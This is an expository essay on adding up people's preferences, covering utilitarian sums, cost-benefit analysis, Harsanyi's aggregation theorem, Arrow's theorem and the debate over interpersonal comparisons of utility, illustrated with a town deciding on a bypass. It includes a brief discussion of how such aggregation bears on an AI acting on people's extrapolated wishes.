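# Adding up people's preferences: utilitarian sums, self-reported valuations and comparisons between persons

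## What it means to add up people's gains and losses

Many decisions affect people who want different things, such as when a council picks the route of a road, a parliament sets a tax, or a company trains an AI model on the ratings of thousands of people. One old way to decide is to put a number on what each person gains or loses under each option, add up the numbers, and choose the option with the largest total. Utilitarianism, the moral doctrine that ranks outcomes by the total well-being of the people in them, is based on this procedure. So is cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to evaluate roads, dams and regulations, and which measures gains and losses in money.

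To add up people's gains and losses, we list the options and the people they affect, get a number from each person for each option, add up the numbers for each option, and choose the one with the highest total. The addition is easy, but the list of people and the numbers are hard to get right, as a small example shows.

### A town and its bypass

Suppose a town is considering a bypass that would affect only three people. Ana lives on the main street and wants the lorries gone. Ben would save a few minutes on his way to work. Carl has a house beside the planned route. Each of them states what the bypass is worth to them in money, after subtracting whatever they would have to pay towards it.

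| Person | Yearly income | Gain or loss from the bypass, by own account |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25,000 | +3,000 |
| Ben | 75,000 | +1,000 |
| Carl | 200,000 | −6,000 |
| Total | | −2,000 |

Leaving things as they are counts as zero for all three, so the bypass needs a total above zero. Its total is −2,000, so the town rejects it.

A vote would have produced the opposite result, two to one, because it counts only which option each person prefers. The sum also counts how much each person cares, so Carl's one large loss outweighs the two smaller gains. This makes adding attractive, but it also makes the result depend heavily on whether 6,000 is the right number for Carl.

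Economists call Ana's 3,000 her willingness to pay, the most she would give up to get the bypass. They call Carl's 6,000 his willingness to accept, the least he would take to put up with it. If the town instead asked Carl how much he would pay to stop the road, his answer might well be lower, because his wealth limits what he can pay but not what he can ask for in compensation. So the figure depends partly on how the town words its question, even if Carl answers honestly.

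### What the numbers measure

The money figures stand in for what economists and philosophers call utility. The word can mean either a number for how strongly a person prefers an outcome or a number for how good that outcome is for the person. Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, describes the modern economist's version of the first sense, in which utility summarises what people choose, with no claim about what goes on in their heads. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, use the second sense, and warn that preferences and well-being can differ when people choose irrationally, know too little or care about others. Ben, for example, might want the bypass partly for the sake of Ana's lungs, though cleaner air on her street does nothing for him. A sum of preferences then counts part of Ana's benefit twice, once in her figure and again in his,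 while a sum of well-being counts it only in hers.

Utility numbers also differ in how much information they carry. Ordinal numbers carry only a ranking. If Ana likes the bypass best, a wider main street next and no change least, then 3, 2, 1 represents her ordinal utility, and so does 100, 2, 1. Adding such numbers across people is pointless, because anyone could change the total at will without changing anyone's ranking. Cardinal numbers also fix the relative size of the differences, so we can say, for example, that Ana's step from no change to a wider street is half as big as her step from a wider street to a bypass.

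In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann devised a way to build a cardinal scale from gambles. A very bad outcome is set at 0 and a very good one at 100. Ana then chooses between the bypass for certain and a lottery ticket that brings the very good outcome if she wins and the very bad one if she loses. If she switches to the ticket once its chance of winning reaches 75 per cent, the bypass scores 75. As Binmore explains, the scale works like a thermometer's. If the two outcomes are set at 32 and 212 instead, the bypass scores 167, but the number represents the same thing. By the 1940s many economists had lost interest in cardinal numbers, having found that they could prove their favourite theorems without them. The essay *Welfare Economics* dates this "ordinalist revolution" to around the 1930s.

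The utilitarian sum needs them, however. Write $U_i(x)$ for person $i$'s utility under option $x$. The sum is

$$W(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x),$$

where the weights $w_i$ are all 1 in the plain version. Option $x$ beats option $y$ when $W(x)$ is larger than $W(y)$, which comes to saying that the gains from moving to $x$ outweigh the losses.

If the bypass figures were utility numbers rather than money, adding 10,000 to both of Ana's scores, with and without the bypass, would leave her gain at 3,000 and the verdict unchanged. Doubling both scores would describe Ana alone just as well as the original scale. But her gain would then be 6,000 and the total +1,000, so the town would build the road.

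According to Blackorby and colleagues, each person's utility scale may have its own zero, but all the scales must share a unit. Replacing each $U_i$ with $a_i + bU_i$ leaves the utilitarian ranking unchanged if $b$ is positive and the same for everyone, whatever the individual $a_i$. So a utilitarian has to judge whether Carl loses more than Ana and Ben together gain, but need not know whether Carl is happier than Ana to begin with. A rule that favoured whoever is worst off would need that second comparison. Both kinds of judgement are called interpersonal comparisons of utility, and some economists, most famously Lionel Robbins, have denied that they have any scientific meaning.

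### Bentham and Edgeworth

The English jurist Jeremy Bentham gave the procedure its classic form in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). In the opening chapter he called the community a fiction and defined its interest as "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". To judge an act, Bentham starts with one person and values each pleasure and pain that the act brings, at first and later on, by its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it comes. He then works out whether the pleasures or the pains are greater for that person, and by how much. He does the same for everyone else whose interests are at stake, adds up the good balances and the bad ones, and compares the two totals. Bentham did not expect anyone to carry this out in full before every law or verdict, but offered it as a standard that real deliberation could approach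 more or less closely.

Bentham had doubts about the addition itself, which he called a "fictitious postulatum". In a passage that Binmore quotes, he remarked that one man's happiness will never be another's, and that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Binmore takes this as a point about scales, as if we were comparing the temperatures of two rooms with thermometers that may not use the same degrees. Bentham seems to mean more than that. With a common scale, the town could say that Carl loses more than Ana and Ben gain together, but still no one person would experience the −2,000.

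Bentham did not specify a unit in the chapter that sets out the procedure, but, as Binmore notes, he suggested money elsewhere. Edgeworth's unit in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) was the smallest increment of pleasure that a person can notice. He wrote that comparing one person's happiness with another's "can no longer be shirked" if there is to be any systematic morality, and his rule was that anyone who feels one unit of pleasure for one unit of time counts for one. The total is then a triple sum, over intensity of pleasure, time and people. He observed that a census can count people and clocks can measure time, but he had much less to offer on measuring intensity. He held that the equality of the smallest noticeable steps is a first principle that nobody can prove, and that we can at least see that there is more pleasure in one place than in another.

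Under that unproved principle, a person who notices finer gradations of pleasure has more units to count. Edgeworth accepted a consequence of this kind, that equal shares are best only among people with an equal capacity for pleasure, and that otherwise those with a greater capacity should generally get more. He also thought that one could already tell roughly who they were. Someone who shared his confidence could use the same arithmetic to justify very unequal treatment.

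### Four questions behind one total

The town's −2,000 depends on the answers to four questions: who is on the list, whether a unit means the same for each person, whether each person knows their own gain or loss, and whether they report it truthfully.

The total depends on whose gains and losses the council counts. If Carl's house stands just outside the municipal boundary and the council counts only residents, the total is +4,000 and the bypass goes ahead. If the council keeps Carl and also counts lorry drivers from elsewhere, who would save 2,500 between them, the total is +500. Cost-benefit analysts call the question of whom to count "standing", a term that the textbook chapter *Standing and Perspective in CBA* traces to Whittington and MacRae's *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (1986). Whittington and MacRae listed future generations and nonhuman entities among the hard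 cases. Edgeworth's sum included all sentient beings across all time.

Official guidance on whose gains and losses count is patchy. *The Green Book 2026*, the UK government's guidance on appraising public proposals, defines social value by reference to the whole population that the government serves, not just the state or its taxpayers. On that reading, Carl counts wherever in the country he lives, and so do the drivers. There is less guidance for a town. According to Dobes, in *Defining Regional “Standing” for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, the textbook formula for a country is "the whole of society", but almost nothing has been written about regions. He prefers counting everyone in the country as the default, because counting only a region's residents leads to inconsistent and inefficient choices. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) observe in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit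 Analysis* that most government agencies give only permissive or vague guidance. Analysts therefore have a good deal of discretion over whom to count, enough to decide the result in the bypass case.

Another problem is the unit, because the table adds Ana's money to Carl's as if 1,000 were worth the same to both. Ana's 3,000 is 12 per cent of her yearly income, and Carl's 6,000 is 3 per cent of his. Bentham knew that extra money brings less and less extra happiness as a person grows richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) explains that a sum of money therefore cannot be a direct measure of utility. Some analysts multiply each figure by a weight that depends on income, but two people who earn the same salary and live beside the same road can still suffer from its noise to very different degrees.

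The three may be wrong about their own figures. Carl's 6,000 is a forecast that depends on how loud the road will be, how it will affect the price of his house, and how quickly he will get used to it. If he would really lose only 3,000, the total is +1,000, and any loss below 4,000 would make it positive. Bentham thought people were generally the best judges of their own interests, but not always wise ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difficulty this creates for a legislator. To predict what people will do, a legislator needs to know their interests as they see them, but the legislator aims to serve the interests they would have if they were rational and well informed. People's behaviour is good evidence of the first kind of interest but weaker evidence of the second.

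Finally, Carl may know that he would lose 3,000 but write down 6,000 because the larger figure would stop the road, as he wants. Ben may be tempted to understate his gain if he suspects that the town will charge people in proportion to the benefit they declare.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If a statute fixes the list as Ana, Ben and Carl, the town learns nothing about Carl's 6,000. If the town also had a perfect lie detector, his figure would be sincere, but it could still be a bad forecast. If Carl's forecast were perfect too, the town would have three accurate and honest amounts of money, but still no reason to think that 1,000 matters as much to him as to Ana. Similarly, an ideal rate of exchange between Carl's money and Ana's would scale whatever figure he reports, without correcting it if it were inflated.

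The town also cannot tell from the total which problem it has. The total is −2,000 whether Carl really loses 6,000, has misjudged his loss, or is bluffing. A noise survey might correct a misjudgment, but it wouldn't help if Carl is bluffing, because he would still need a reason to tell the truth.

Sometimes fixing one problem creates another. If the town gives more weight to the gains of people on low incomes and relies on them to report their own earnings, everyone who submits a valuation has a reason to understate their income. If it accepts valuations from anyone who claims to be affected, it may include people who are not.

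## Why use a sum at all

The town could combine the utilities of Ana, Ben and Carl in other ways than by simply adding them. It could multiply them, look only at whoever is worst off, or take square roots before adding, so that gains count for more when they go to people who have little. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham never justified adding in particular. The best-known justification is by the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He derived the sum from two ideas that economists already used all the time: that rational choice under risk maximises expected utility, and that society should be indifferent between two options when everyone in it is.

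### Harsanyi's theorem

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A person's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms if they meet four conditions. The person can rank any two lotteries, and the ranking contains no cycles. Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not change which one the person prefers. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The person's preferences determine these utilities except for the zero and unit of the scale, which can be chosen freely.

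Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms.
2. Society's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

"Society" here means whoever judges what is best overall, such as a council or a single citizen. It follows that for every lottery $p$,

$$W(p) = w_1U_1(p) + w_2U_2(p) + \dots + w_nU_n(p) + b,$$

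where $W$ is society's expected utility, the $U_i$ are the expected utilities of the $n$ people, and the $w_i$ and $b$ are constants.

The three assumptions allow negative weights, so a council that took pleasure in Carl's misery could satisfy them. To rule this out, Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, add the stronger condition that society prefers one lottery to another if at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference. The weights can then all be positive.

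### A proof for two people

Suppose only Ana and Carl are affected, and each cares only about noise at home. There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Ana's street | Carl's garden |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | quiet | quiet |
| Bypass | quiet | noisy |
| No road | noisy | quiet |
| Botched bypass, with lorries on both roads | noisy | noisy |

Let quiet have utility 1 and noise utility 0 on each person's own scale, and let the botched bypass have utility 0 on society's.

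Now compare two coin tosses. The first leads to the tunnel on heads and the botched bypass on tails. The second leads to the bypass on heads and no road on tails. Ana has an even chance of a quiet street in both, and Carl has an even chance of a quiet garden in both, so neither cares which toss the town uses. By the third assumption, society doesn't care either. By the second, society ranks the tosses by expected utility, so

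$$\tfrac12 W(\text{tunnel}) + \tfrac12 W(\text{botched}) = \tfrac12 W(\text{bypass}) + \tfrac12 W(\text{no road}).$$

Since $W(\text{botched})$ is 0, the tunnel's value to society equals the value of the bypass plus the value of building no road. We write $w_A$ for the value of the bypass, which gives quiet only to Ana, and $w_C$ for the value of building no road, which gives quiet only to Carl.

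Partial improvements work the same way. Suppose Ana is indifferent between a night-time lorry ban and a 60 per cent chance of full quiet, so that the ban scores 0.6 on her scale. Compare the ban, with Carl's garden noisy, to a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the bypass and a 40 per cent chance of the botched bypass. Ana is indifferent, and Carl has noise whatever happens. So society is indifferent too, and the ban is worth $0.6w_A$. A noise barrier that scores 0.7 on Carl's scale is worth $0.7w_C$. By the coin-toss argument, the ban and the barrier together are worth $0.6w_A + 0.7w_C$. In general,

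$$W = w_AU_A + w_CU_C.$$

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives essentially this proof, with fruit in place of roads. The proof assumes that every combination of outcomes for Ana and Carl is possible. Harsanyi's own proof also needed this assumption, but he did not state it until 1992. The theorem holds without it, but the proof is then harder and the weights may not be unique. For example, if Ana and Carl had identical utilities for everything, weights of 1 and 1 would give the same totals as weights of 2 and 0.

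### What happens if society does not add

Suppose the council adds the square roots of utilities because it wants to favour equal distributions. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a coin toss decides which of two people does better under each of two plans. The first plan gives the winner a utility of 81 and the loser 9, and the second gives them 64 and 25. The square roots add up to 12 under the first plan and 13 under the second, so the council chooses the second. But each person's expected utility is 45 under the first plan and 44.5 under the second, so the council has rejected the plan that both people prefer.

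The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Its main argument for adding is that if an AI satisfies the expected-utility axioms but does not maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, there is some possible choice in which everyone prefers one option and the AI does not.

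The council, though, knows that one person will end up with 9 under the first plan, whichever way the coin lands. Each person likes that plan because they might get 81, but at most one of them will. So the argument for adding depends on whether society should defer to what people want before the coin lands, even if it knows the result will be very unequal.

### The theorem does not choose the weights

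In the proof, $w_A$ was society's own utility for the bypass, and $w_C$ its utility for no road. So $w_A$ is greater than $w_C$ if the council prefers the bypass, and smaller if it prefers no road. Either preference satisfies all three assumptions, so the council can't use the theorem to decide whether to build the road.

The theorem does require the council's judgements to be consistent with one another. If the council thinks full quiet for Ana matters twice as much as full quiet for Carl, it must also prefer the night-time ban with noise for Carl, worth 1.2, to no road, worth 1.

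The weights also have no meaning apart from the scales. If we scored full quiet for Ana as 10 instead of 1, rescaled her other scores to match, and divided her weight by ten, every total would stay the same. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, therefore describes the weights as inseparable from the utilities. Giving everyone a weight of 1 is impartial only if the units are already comparable. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the individual scales so that all the weights are equal. Nothing in the theorem justifies that choice, as Mongin and Pivato point out, and they prefer his earlier view that each observer brings their own weighting.

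Harsanyi argued that a rational and impartial person must act as if they compared people's utilities, even if they lack the facts to do so objectively. Philosophers disagree about how his theorem relates to these comparisons. John Broome wrote that the theorem presupposes them. Richard Jeffrey wrote that we can derive them from the theorem, given a social ranking that we judge to be fair. Jacob Nebel argues that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. The case of the two councils supports Nebel's view. Jeffrey is right that we can infer comparisons from a ranking we already trust, but the town has no such ranking.

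If we can already compare levels of well-being, we can follow Gustafsson and Kowalczyk in adding the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together with the theorem, this principle gives everyone the same utility scale and the same weight. But to apply it, the town has to know when Ana and Carl are equally well off. Harsanyi tries to supply that comparison with his other well-known argument, about an observer with an equal chance of being anyone.

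### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the second assumption, that society's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Suppose the town has a grant to soundproof one house, and Ana and her neighbour need it equally. The town can toss a coin to decide who gets the grant, or give it to Ana outright.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss: Ana's utility | 1 | 0 |
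| Coin toss: neighbour's utility | 0 | 1 |
| Grant to Ana: Ana's utility | 1 | 1 |
| Grant to Ana: neighbour's utility | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1 in every case, so a society that adds with equal weights is indifferent between them. Diamond thought it should prefer the coin toss, which gives the neighbour a "fair shake". But this preference violates the axioms, because if society is indifferent between Ana and the neighbour getting the grant, giving it to the neighbour instead of Ana on tails cannot make the plan better.

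Harsanyi replied in 1975 that society should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question, because the example is meant to test whether those standards are right for society. Harsanyi's better reply was that the neighbour had already been in a lottery, the one that decided who would be born with which advantages. Once we count that lottery, he argued, we have no reason to prefer holding a second one. The neighbour might object that she doesn't remember the first lottery and still wants a chance in this one. Mongin and Pivato also note that we may reasonably treat uncertainty about who we are differently from uncertainty about what we get.

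Later defenders of expected utility say that the two zeros for the neighbour in the table should not be the same number, because losing a fair toss is a different outcome from never having had a chance. This rescues the axioms and explains why the town would not toss the coin again after Ana won. *Fairness and risk attitudes* partly agrees with this reply but doubts that it settles the matter, because its defenders do not say exactly how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether this is possible without contradiction. Redescribing the outcomes also complicates the theorem's proof, which combined outcomes for Ana and Carl freely. That is harder to do if an outcome for the neighbour includes the fact that she lost a toss to Ana.

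Sen also noticed early on that the example depends on comparing how well off the two people are. If the neighbour's 0 were a comfortable life and Ana's 1 a miserable one, giving Ana the grant would not look unfair. Diamond's objection is therefore partly that a sum leaves out what we know about who is better off.

People who reject the axioms for the sake of fairness do not all want the same thing. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico compare two plans in which two people's utilities always sum to 4. The first plan always gives the same person 3 and the other 1. Under the second, a coin toss decides who gets 4 and who gets 0. Someone who cares about equal results prefers the first plan because it always leaves a smaller gap, while someone who cares about equal chances prefers the second because it gives both people an expected utility of 2.

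### A sum of what?

Harsanyi presented the theorem as a justification of utilitarianism. Sen called it "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it shows how we can write down certain preferences but does not prove that social welfare is the sum of people's well-being. John Weymark later developed the criticism.

Utilitarians want to add benefits, but the numbers the theorem adds may combine benefit with caution. The night-time ban scored 0.6 because Ana would swap it for a 60 per cent chance of full quiet. The ban may give her 60 per cent of the benefit of full quiet. Or it may give her only 40 per cent, but she dislikes gambling and wants better odds before she gives up a sure thing. Her choices and her utility number are the same in both cases.

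In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have a well-being of 5 each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other 0, they add up to about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent, but a society that follows the theorem prefers the equal outcome. That society is prioritarian, meaning it gives priority to gains for people who are worse off.

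This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a council that took square roots overruled everyone. That council applied them to utilities that already included people's attitudes to risk. Under the theorem, society can be averse to inequality in well-being only to the extent that people are averse to risk in their own lives.

Weymark's point is that the sum depends on how we choose to write preferences down as numbers, a choice usually made for convenience. If we cube all of Ana's expected utilities, the results still rank every lottery correctly, but a lottery's utility no longer equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If we wrote her preferences that way, society's utility would no longer be a plain weighted sum of hers and other people's.

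There are three main replies:

- **Harsanyi** thought that Sen was objecting to a word. If society always maximises a weighted sum of these utilities, he saw no point in refusing to call them welfare.
- **Greaves** gives this position a better defence. She argues that before the 1940s "well-being" had no precise scale. We might know that one box is bigger than another because it doesn't fit through the door, but "twice as big" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Harsanyi picked one way of making well-being precise, so on her view he did not confuse it with something else. She accepts, however, that the theorem gives only a weighted sum.
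- **Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*,** start with a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by the sum of well-being. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical conditions, they prove that the well-being numbers must then be expected-utility numbers as well. So anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions maximises a weighted sum of well-being.

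The last argument is rigorous, but Sen can reject its main assumption. If Ana is cautious about risks to her own well-being, a classical utilitarian cannot both add well-being and respect her preferences over lotteries. Harsanyi's conditions would then be incompatible with classical utilitarianism, so they could not justify it.

We could close the gap by assuming that a gamble is better for a person exactly when it offers more expected well-being. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis and finds it implausible at first sight, since it implies that an even chance of doubling or losing all one's well-being is just as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that risk neutrality is the natural candidate if everyone must share one attitude to risk, but it is hard to believe that everyone must.

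Greaves may be right that the dispute is about the meaning of a word, but the town still has to choose a scale. It could ask Ana about lotteries, or about how many years with the ban would be as good as one year of full quiet. If the two methods give different numbers, the choice between them can change the total and therefore whether the town builds the road.

### When people disagree about the odds

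Everyone accepts the probabilities in Harsanyi's lotteries, but there are no agreed probabilities for the effects of a new road. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that lorry traffic will grow, while Carl thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will fall. Suppose also that a plan affects them as follows, with numbers from Mongin and Pivato.

| | Traffic grows | Traffic falls | Expected gain by own odds |
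|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Carl's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Ana's utility | +20 | −10 | +8 |
| Carl's utility | −10 | +20 | +8 |

Both prefer the plan to doing nothing, which would give each of them 0. But they agree only because each expects to win at the other's expense. Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity.

In this case the total is +10 in either state. If we change the −10s to −25s, each of them still expects to gain 2, but the total is −5 whether traffic grows or falls. A council that respects unanimous preferences has to adopt the plan, while a council that adds gains and losses with equal weights has to reject it, whatever it believes about traffic.

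Different weights might fix this example, but not the general problem. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people have different utilities and agree on at least one comparison, society can satisfy the expected-utility axioms and respect their unanimous preferences only if the two people also have the same probabilities. This is because the expected sum multiplies each person's utility by that person's own probability. Ana gives traffic growth a probability of 0.6 and Carl gives it 0.4, so her utility counts 1.5 times as much as his if traffic grows. If traffic falls, the probabilities are reversed and hers counts two thirds as much. Society's utility for an outcome would have to weigh Ana and Carl differently depending on the traffic, which a single utility function cannot do.

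One repair is to respect unanimity only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed that society then adds people's utilities for outcomes and uses a weighted average of their probabilities. That brings back the sum, but Mongin and Pivato found a case where it goes wrong. Ana and Carl both start by giving three states probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 per cent. One plan pays them both in the first and third states, and another pays them both in the second. Ana then learns that the third state is ruled out, and Carl learns that the first is. Each is now 96 per cent sure that the first plan will pay. Since they agree on that probability and both prefer the first plan, the repaired rule selects it. But if they pooled what they know, they would realise that the second state is certain and that the first plan will pay nothing.

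Another response is to respect people's preferences about outcomes but not their forecasts. The town would ask Ana and Carl what heavier and lighter traffic would be worth to them, and work out the probabilities itself. In the discussion below *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, its author similarly argued that an AI could follow what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as it did. But what counts as an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. "Traffic grows" is itself a lottery over how many lorries pass at night, and Ana and Carl may disagree about those odds too. This still seems the better option for the town, because it can check and improve a traffic forecast.

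### Arrow's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem uses cardinal utilities for each person. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, is about what a society can do with rankings alone. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a complete social ranking without cycles. We also want two further conditions to hold:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
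- How society ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all these requirements are dictatorships, in which society always adopts the strict preferences of one particular person.

Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Suppose the town adds a tunnel, funded by local taxes, to its options. From best to worst, Ana ranks them tunnel, bypass, no road; Ben ranks them bypass, no road, tunnel; and Carl ranks them no road, tunnel, bypass. Two of the three then prefer the bypass to no road, two prefer no road to the tunnel, and two prefer the tunnel to the bypass, so whichever option the town chooses, a majority prefers another.

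Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal utilities don't solve this unless we can also compare people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, show why. When society compares two options, it has only two numbers from each person. Suppose Carl's are 5 and 2. If his zero and unit are arbitrary, we can multiply both by 33 and subtract 65, which gives 100 and 1 and makes the same preference look very strong. Only the order of the two numbers is meaningful, so we are back to rankings.

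Harsanyi avoids Arrow's conclusion because he starts from one fixed set of individual preferences and one social ranking. If we change the unit on Carl's scale, we can adjust his weight to compensate. Arrow wanted a single rule for every possible set of preferences, and to use such a rule we need a way to tell when a larger number means that Carl cares more.

### What each rule needs to know

Sen proposed classifying rules by the information they use. If a rule gives the same result after we rescale people's utilities in some way, it doesn't depend on whatever the rescaling changed. Consider two plans, with the utility of doing nothing set at 0 for everyone.

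| | Ana | Ben | Carl | Sum | Lowest | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 3 | 72 |
| Plan Y | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 64 |

Choosing the plan with the highest sum selects Y, and so does majority voting, because Ben and Carl both prefer it. The maximin rule, which chooses the plan under which the worst-off person does best, selects X. So does maximising the product of gains, the rule behind Nash's solution to bargaining problems.

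If we double all of Ana's numbers, the sums become 17 for X and 16 for Y, so the sum now favours X. The lowest utilities become 3 and 4, so maximin now favours Y. The products double to 144 and 128, which still favours X, and the vote does not change. If we instead add 10 to all of Ana's numbers, including the one for doing nothing, only the maximin choice changes.

The table below shows, for each rule, which rescalings never change its result. Blackorby and Bossert cover the sum and maximin, and the other two rows follow from the definitions.

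| Rule | Any order-preserving change, different for each person | New zero and new unit for each person | New zero for each person, same new unit for all | Same order-preserving change for everyone | Comparison between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | none |
| Product of gains | can change | unchanged | unchanged | can change | none, but needs a status quo |
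| Sum | can change | can change | unchanged | can change | gains and losses |
| Maximin | can change | can change | can change | unchanged | levels |

Majority voting needs the least information, but it can produce cycles. The product of gains needs no comparisons between people because it measures each person's gain from the status quo. That breaks Arrow's second condition, since the ranking of X and Y can depend on what people think of a third option, doing nothing. The sum and maximin both need comparisons between people. The sum compares some people's gains with others' losses, while maximin compares people's levels, but only to find who is worse off.

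If both kinds of comparison are possible, there is an argument for adding that does not involve risk. Blackorby and Bossert describe a theorem, due to Eric Maskin, that only the unweighted sum meets five requirements when there are three or more people. The ranking must not depend on people's names, and society must prefer any change that helps someone and hurts nobody. People whom a choice does not affect must have no influence on it. The ranking must also stay the same if everyone's scale gets the same new zero and unit, and small changes in utility must not cause sudden jumps in the ranking.

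The last requirement excludes leximin, a version of maximin that uses the next-worst-off person to break ties. Under leximin, the smallest gain to the worst off outweighs any loss to people who are better off, provided that the worst off remain the worst off. Someone who accepts this priority can reject the requirement and keep leximin, which meets all the others. So the theorem narrows the choice, but a utilitarian still has to explain why small gains to the worst off should not always outweigh large losses to others.

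For the three people in the original bypass case, the sum needs two exchange rates, such as one between Ana's units and Ben's and one between Ana's and Carl's. If the figures there were utilities, and Ana's and Ben's units counted equally, the two of them would together gain 4,000 units and Carl would lose 6,000 of his. The town should then build the road if one of Carl's units is worth less than two thirds of one of theirs.

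## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

The town could decide whether one of Carl's units is worth less than two thirds of one of Ana's or Ben's by looking for evidence, making a moral judgement, or adopting a rule that rescales everyone's numbers before adding them. Binmore (2009) remarks in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that there are at least as many views on how to compare people's welfare as there are authors who write about it. Some of those authors think no evidence could answer the question.

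### Jevons and Robbins

William Stanley Jevons, a founder of the theory of marginal utility, saw no way to compare the feelings in one mind with those in another. He wrote in 1871 that one mind might, for all we know, be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, and that nobody could ever discover the difference if it had the same ratio in all directions. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes the passage in full.

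His argument is that choices don't reveal the units of a person's feelings. Suppose Carl feels everything a thousand times as strongly as Ana does, including the noise of lorries and the pain of paying for double glazing. Each of his choices weighs one of his own feelings against another, so the factor of a thousand cancels out and he chooses exactly as he would without it. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the same point in modern terms, saying that choices are not enough to determine how strong one person's preferences are compared with another's. Jevons thought economics could manage without such comparisons, because people weigh their motives only against their other motives.

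Lionel Robbins turned this doubt into a limit on what economists may claim as scientists. His *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) argues that if we disagree about whether someone prefers one good to another at given prices, we can ask them or watch what they buy. But if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking them won't help, since each may claim to get more. A blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction, and introspection doesn't show either of them what the other feels.

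Robbins knew that people compare each other's satisfaction every day. He thought these comparisons were conventions, because they have varied greatly between times and places. Western democracies assume, for tax purposes, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If a visitor from another civilisation replied that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction as their inferiors, we might call his view hateful, but we could not prove him wrong. Robbins wrote that being told, as a fact, that he and his neighbour were equally capable of satisfaction "fills me with unutterable fury", though he was happy to accept the assumption as a convenience.

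Robbins mainly objected to the argument that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction because an extra pound means less to someone who already has many. He thought economists had no scientific grounds for extending the law of diminishing marginal utility from one person's spending to comparisons between people. He also thought that a larger total would not settle whether to move the money. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, distinguishes two kinds of judgement that Robbins excluded from science: comparisons of different people's utilities, and claims about which ends society ought to pursue. Even if the town could measure satisfaction perfectly, it would still need a judgement of the second kind to conclude that it should build the road.

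Robbins accepted that economists could speak about ethics. Botany is not aesthetics, he wrote, but botanists may still have views on how to lay out a garden. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender" and described his own politics as a provisional utilitarianism that counts each person as one. He denied only that science could establish comparisons between people. A commentary on Mises Wire, a site devoted to the Austrian school of economics, corrects the belief that he dismissed such comparisons as meaningless.

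How far the town should follow him depends on how precise a comparison it needs. Jevons's argument is sound, but it shows only that choices don't fix the unit of each person's utility. The town also knows about Carl's health, his sleep and the thickness of his walls. To compare him with Ana using these facts, it has to assume that people who are alike in these respects feel much the same. Robbins was right that no choice could test that assumption, but scientists and ordinary people rely on similar ones whenever they conclude that someone else is in pain at all. It seems excessive to say that a doctor who treats a crushed hand before a grazed knee is merely following a convention.

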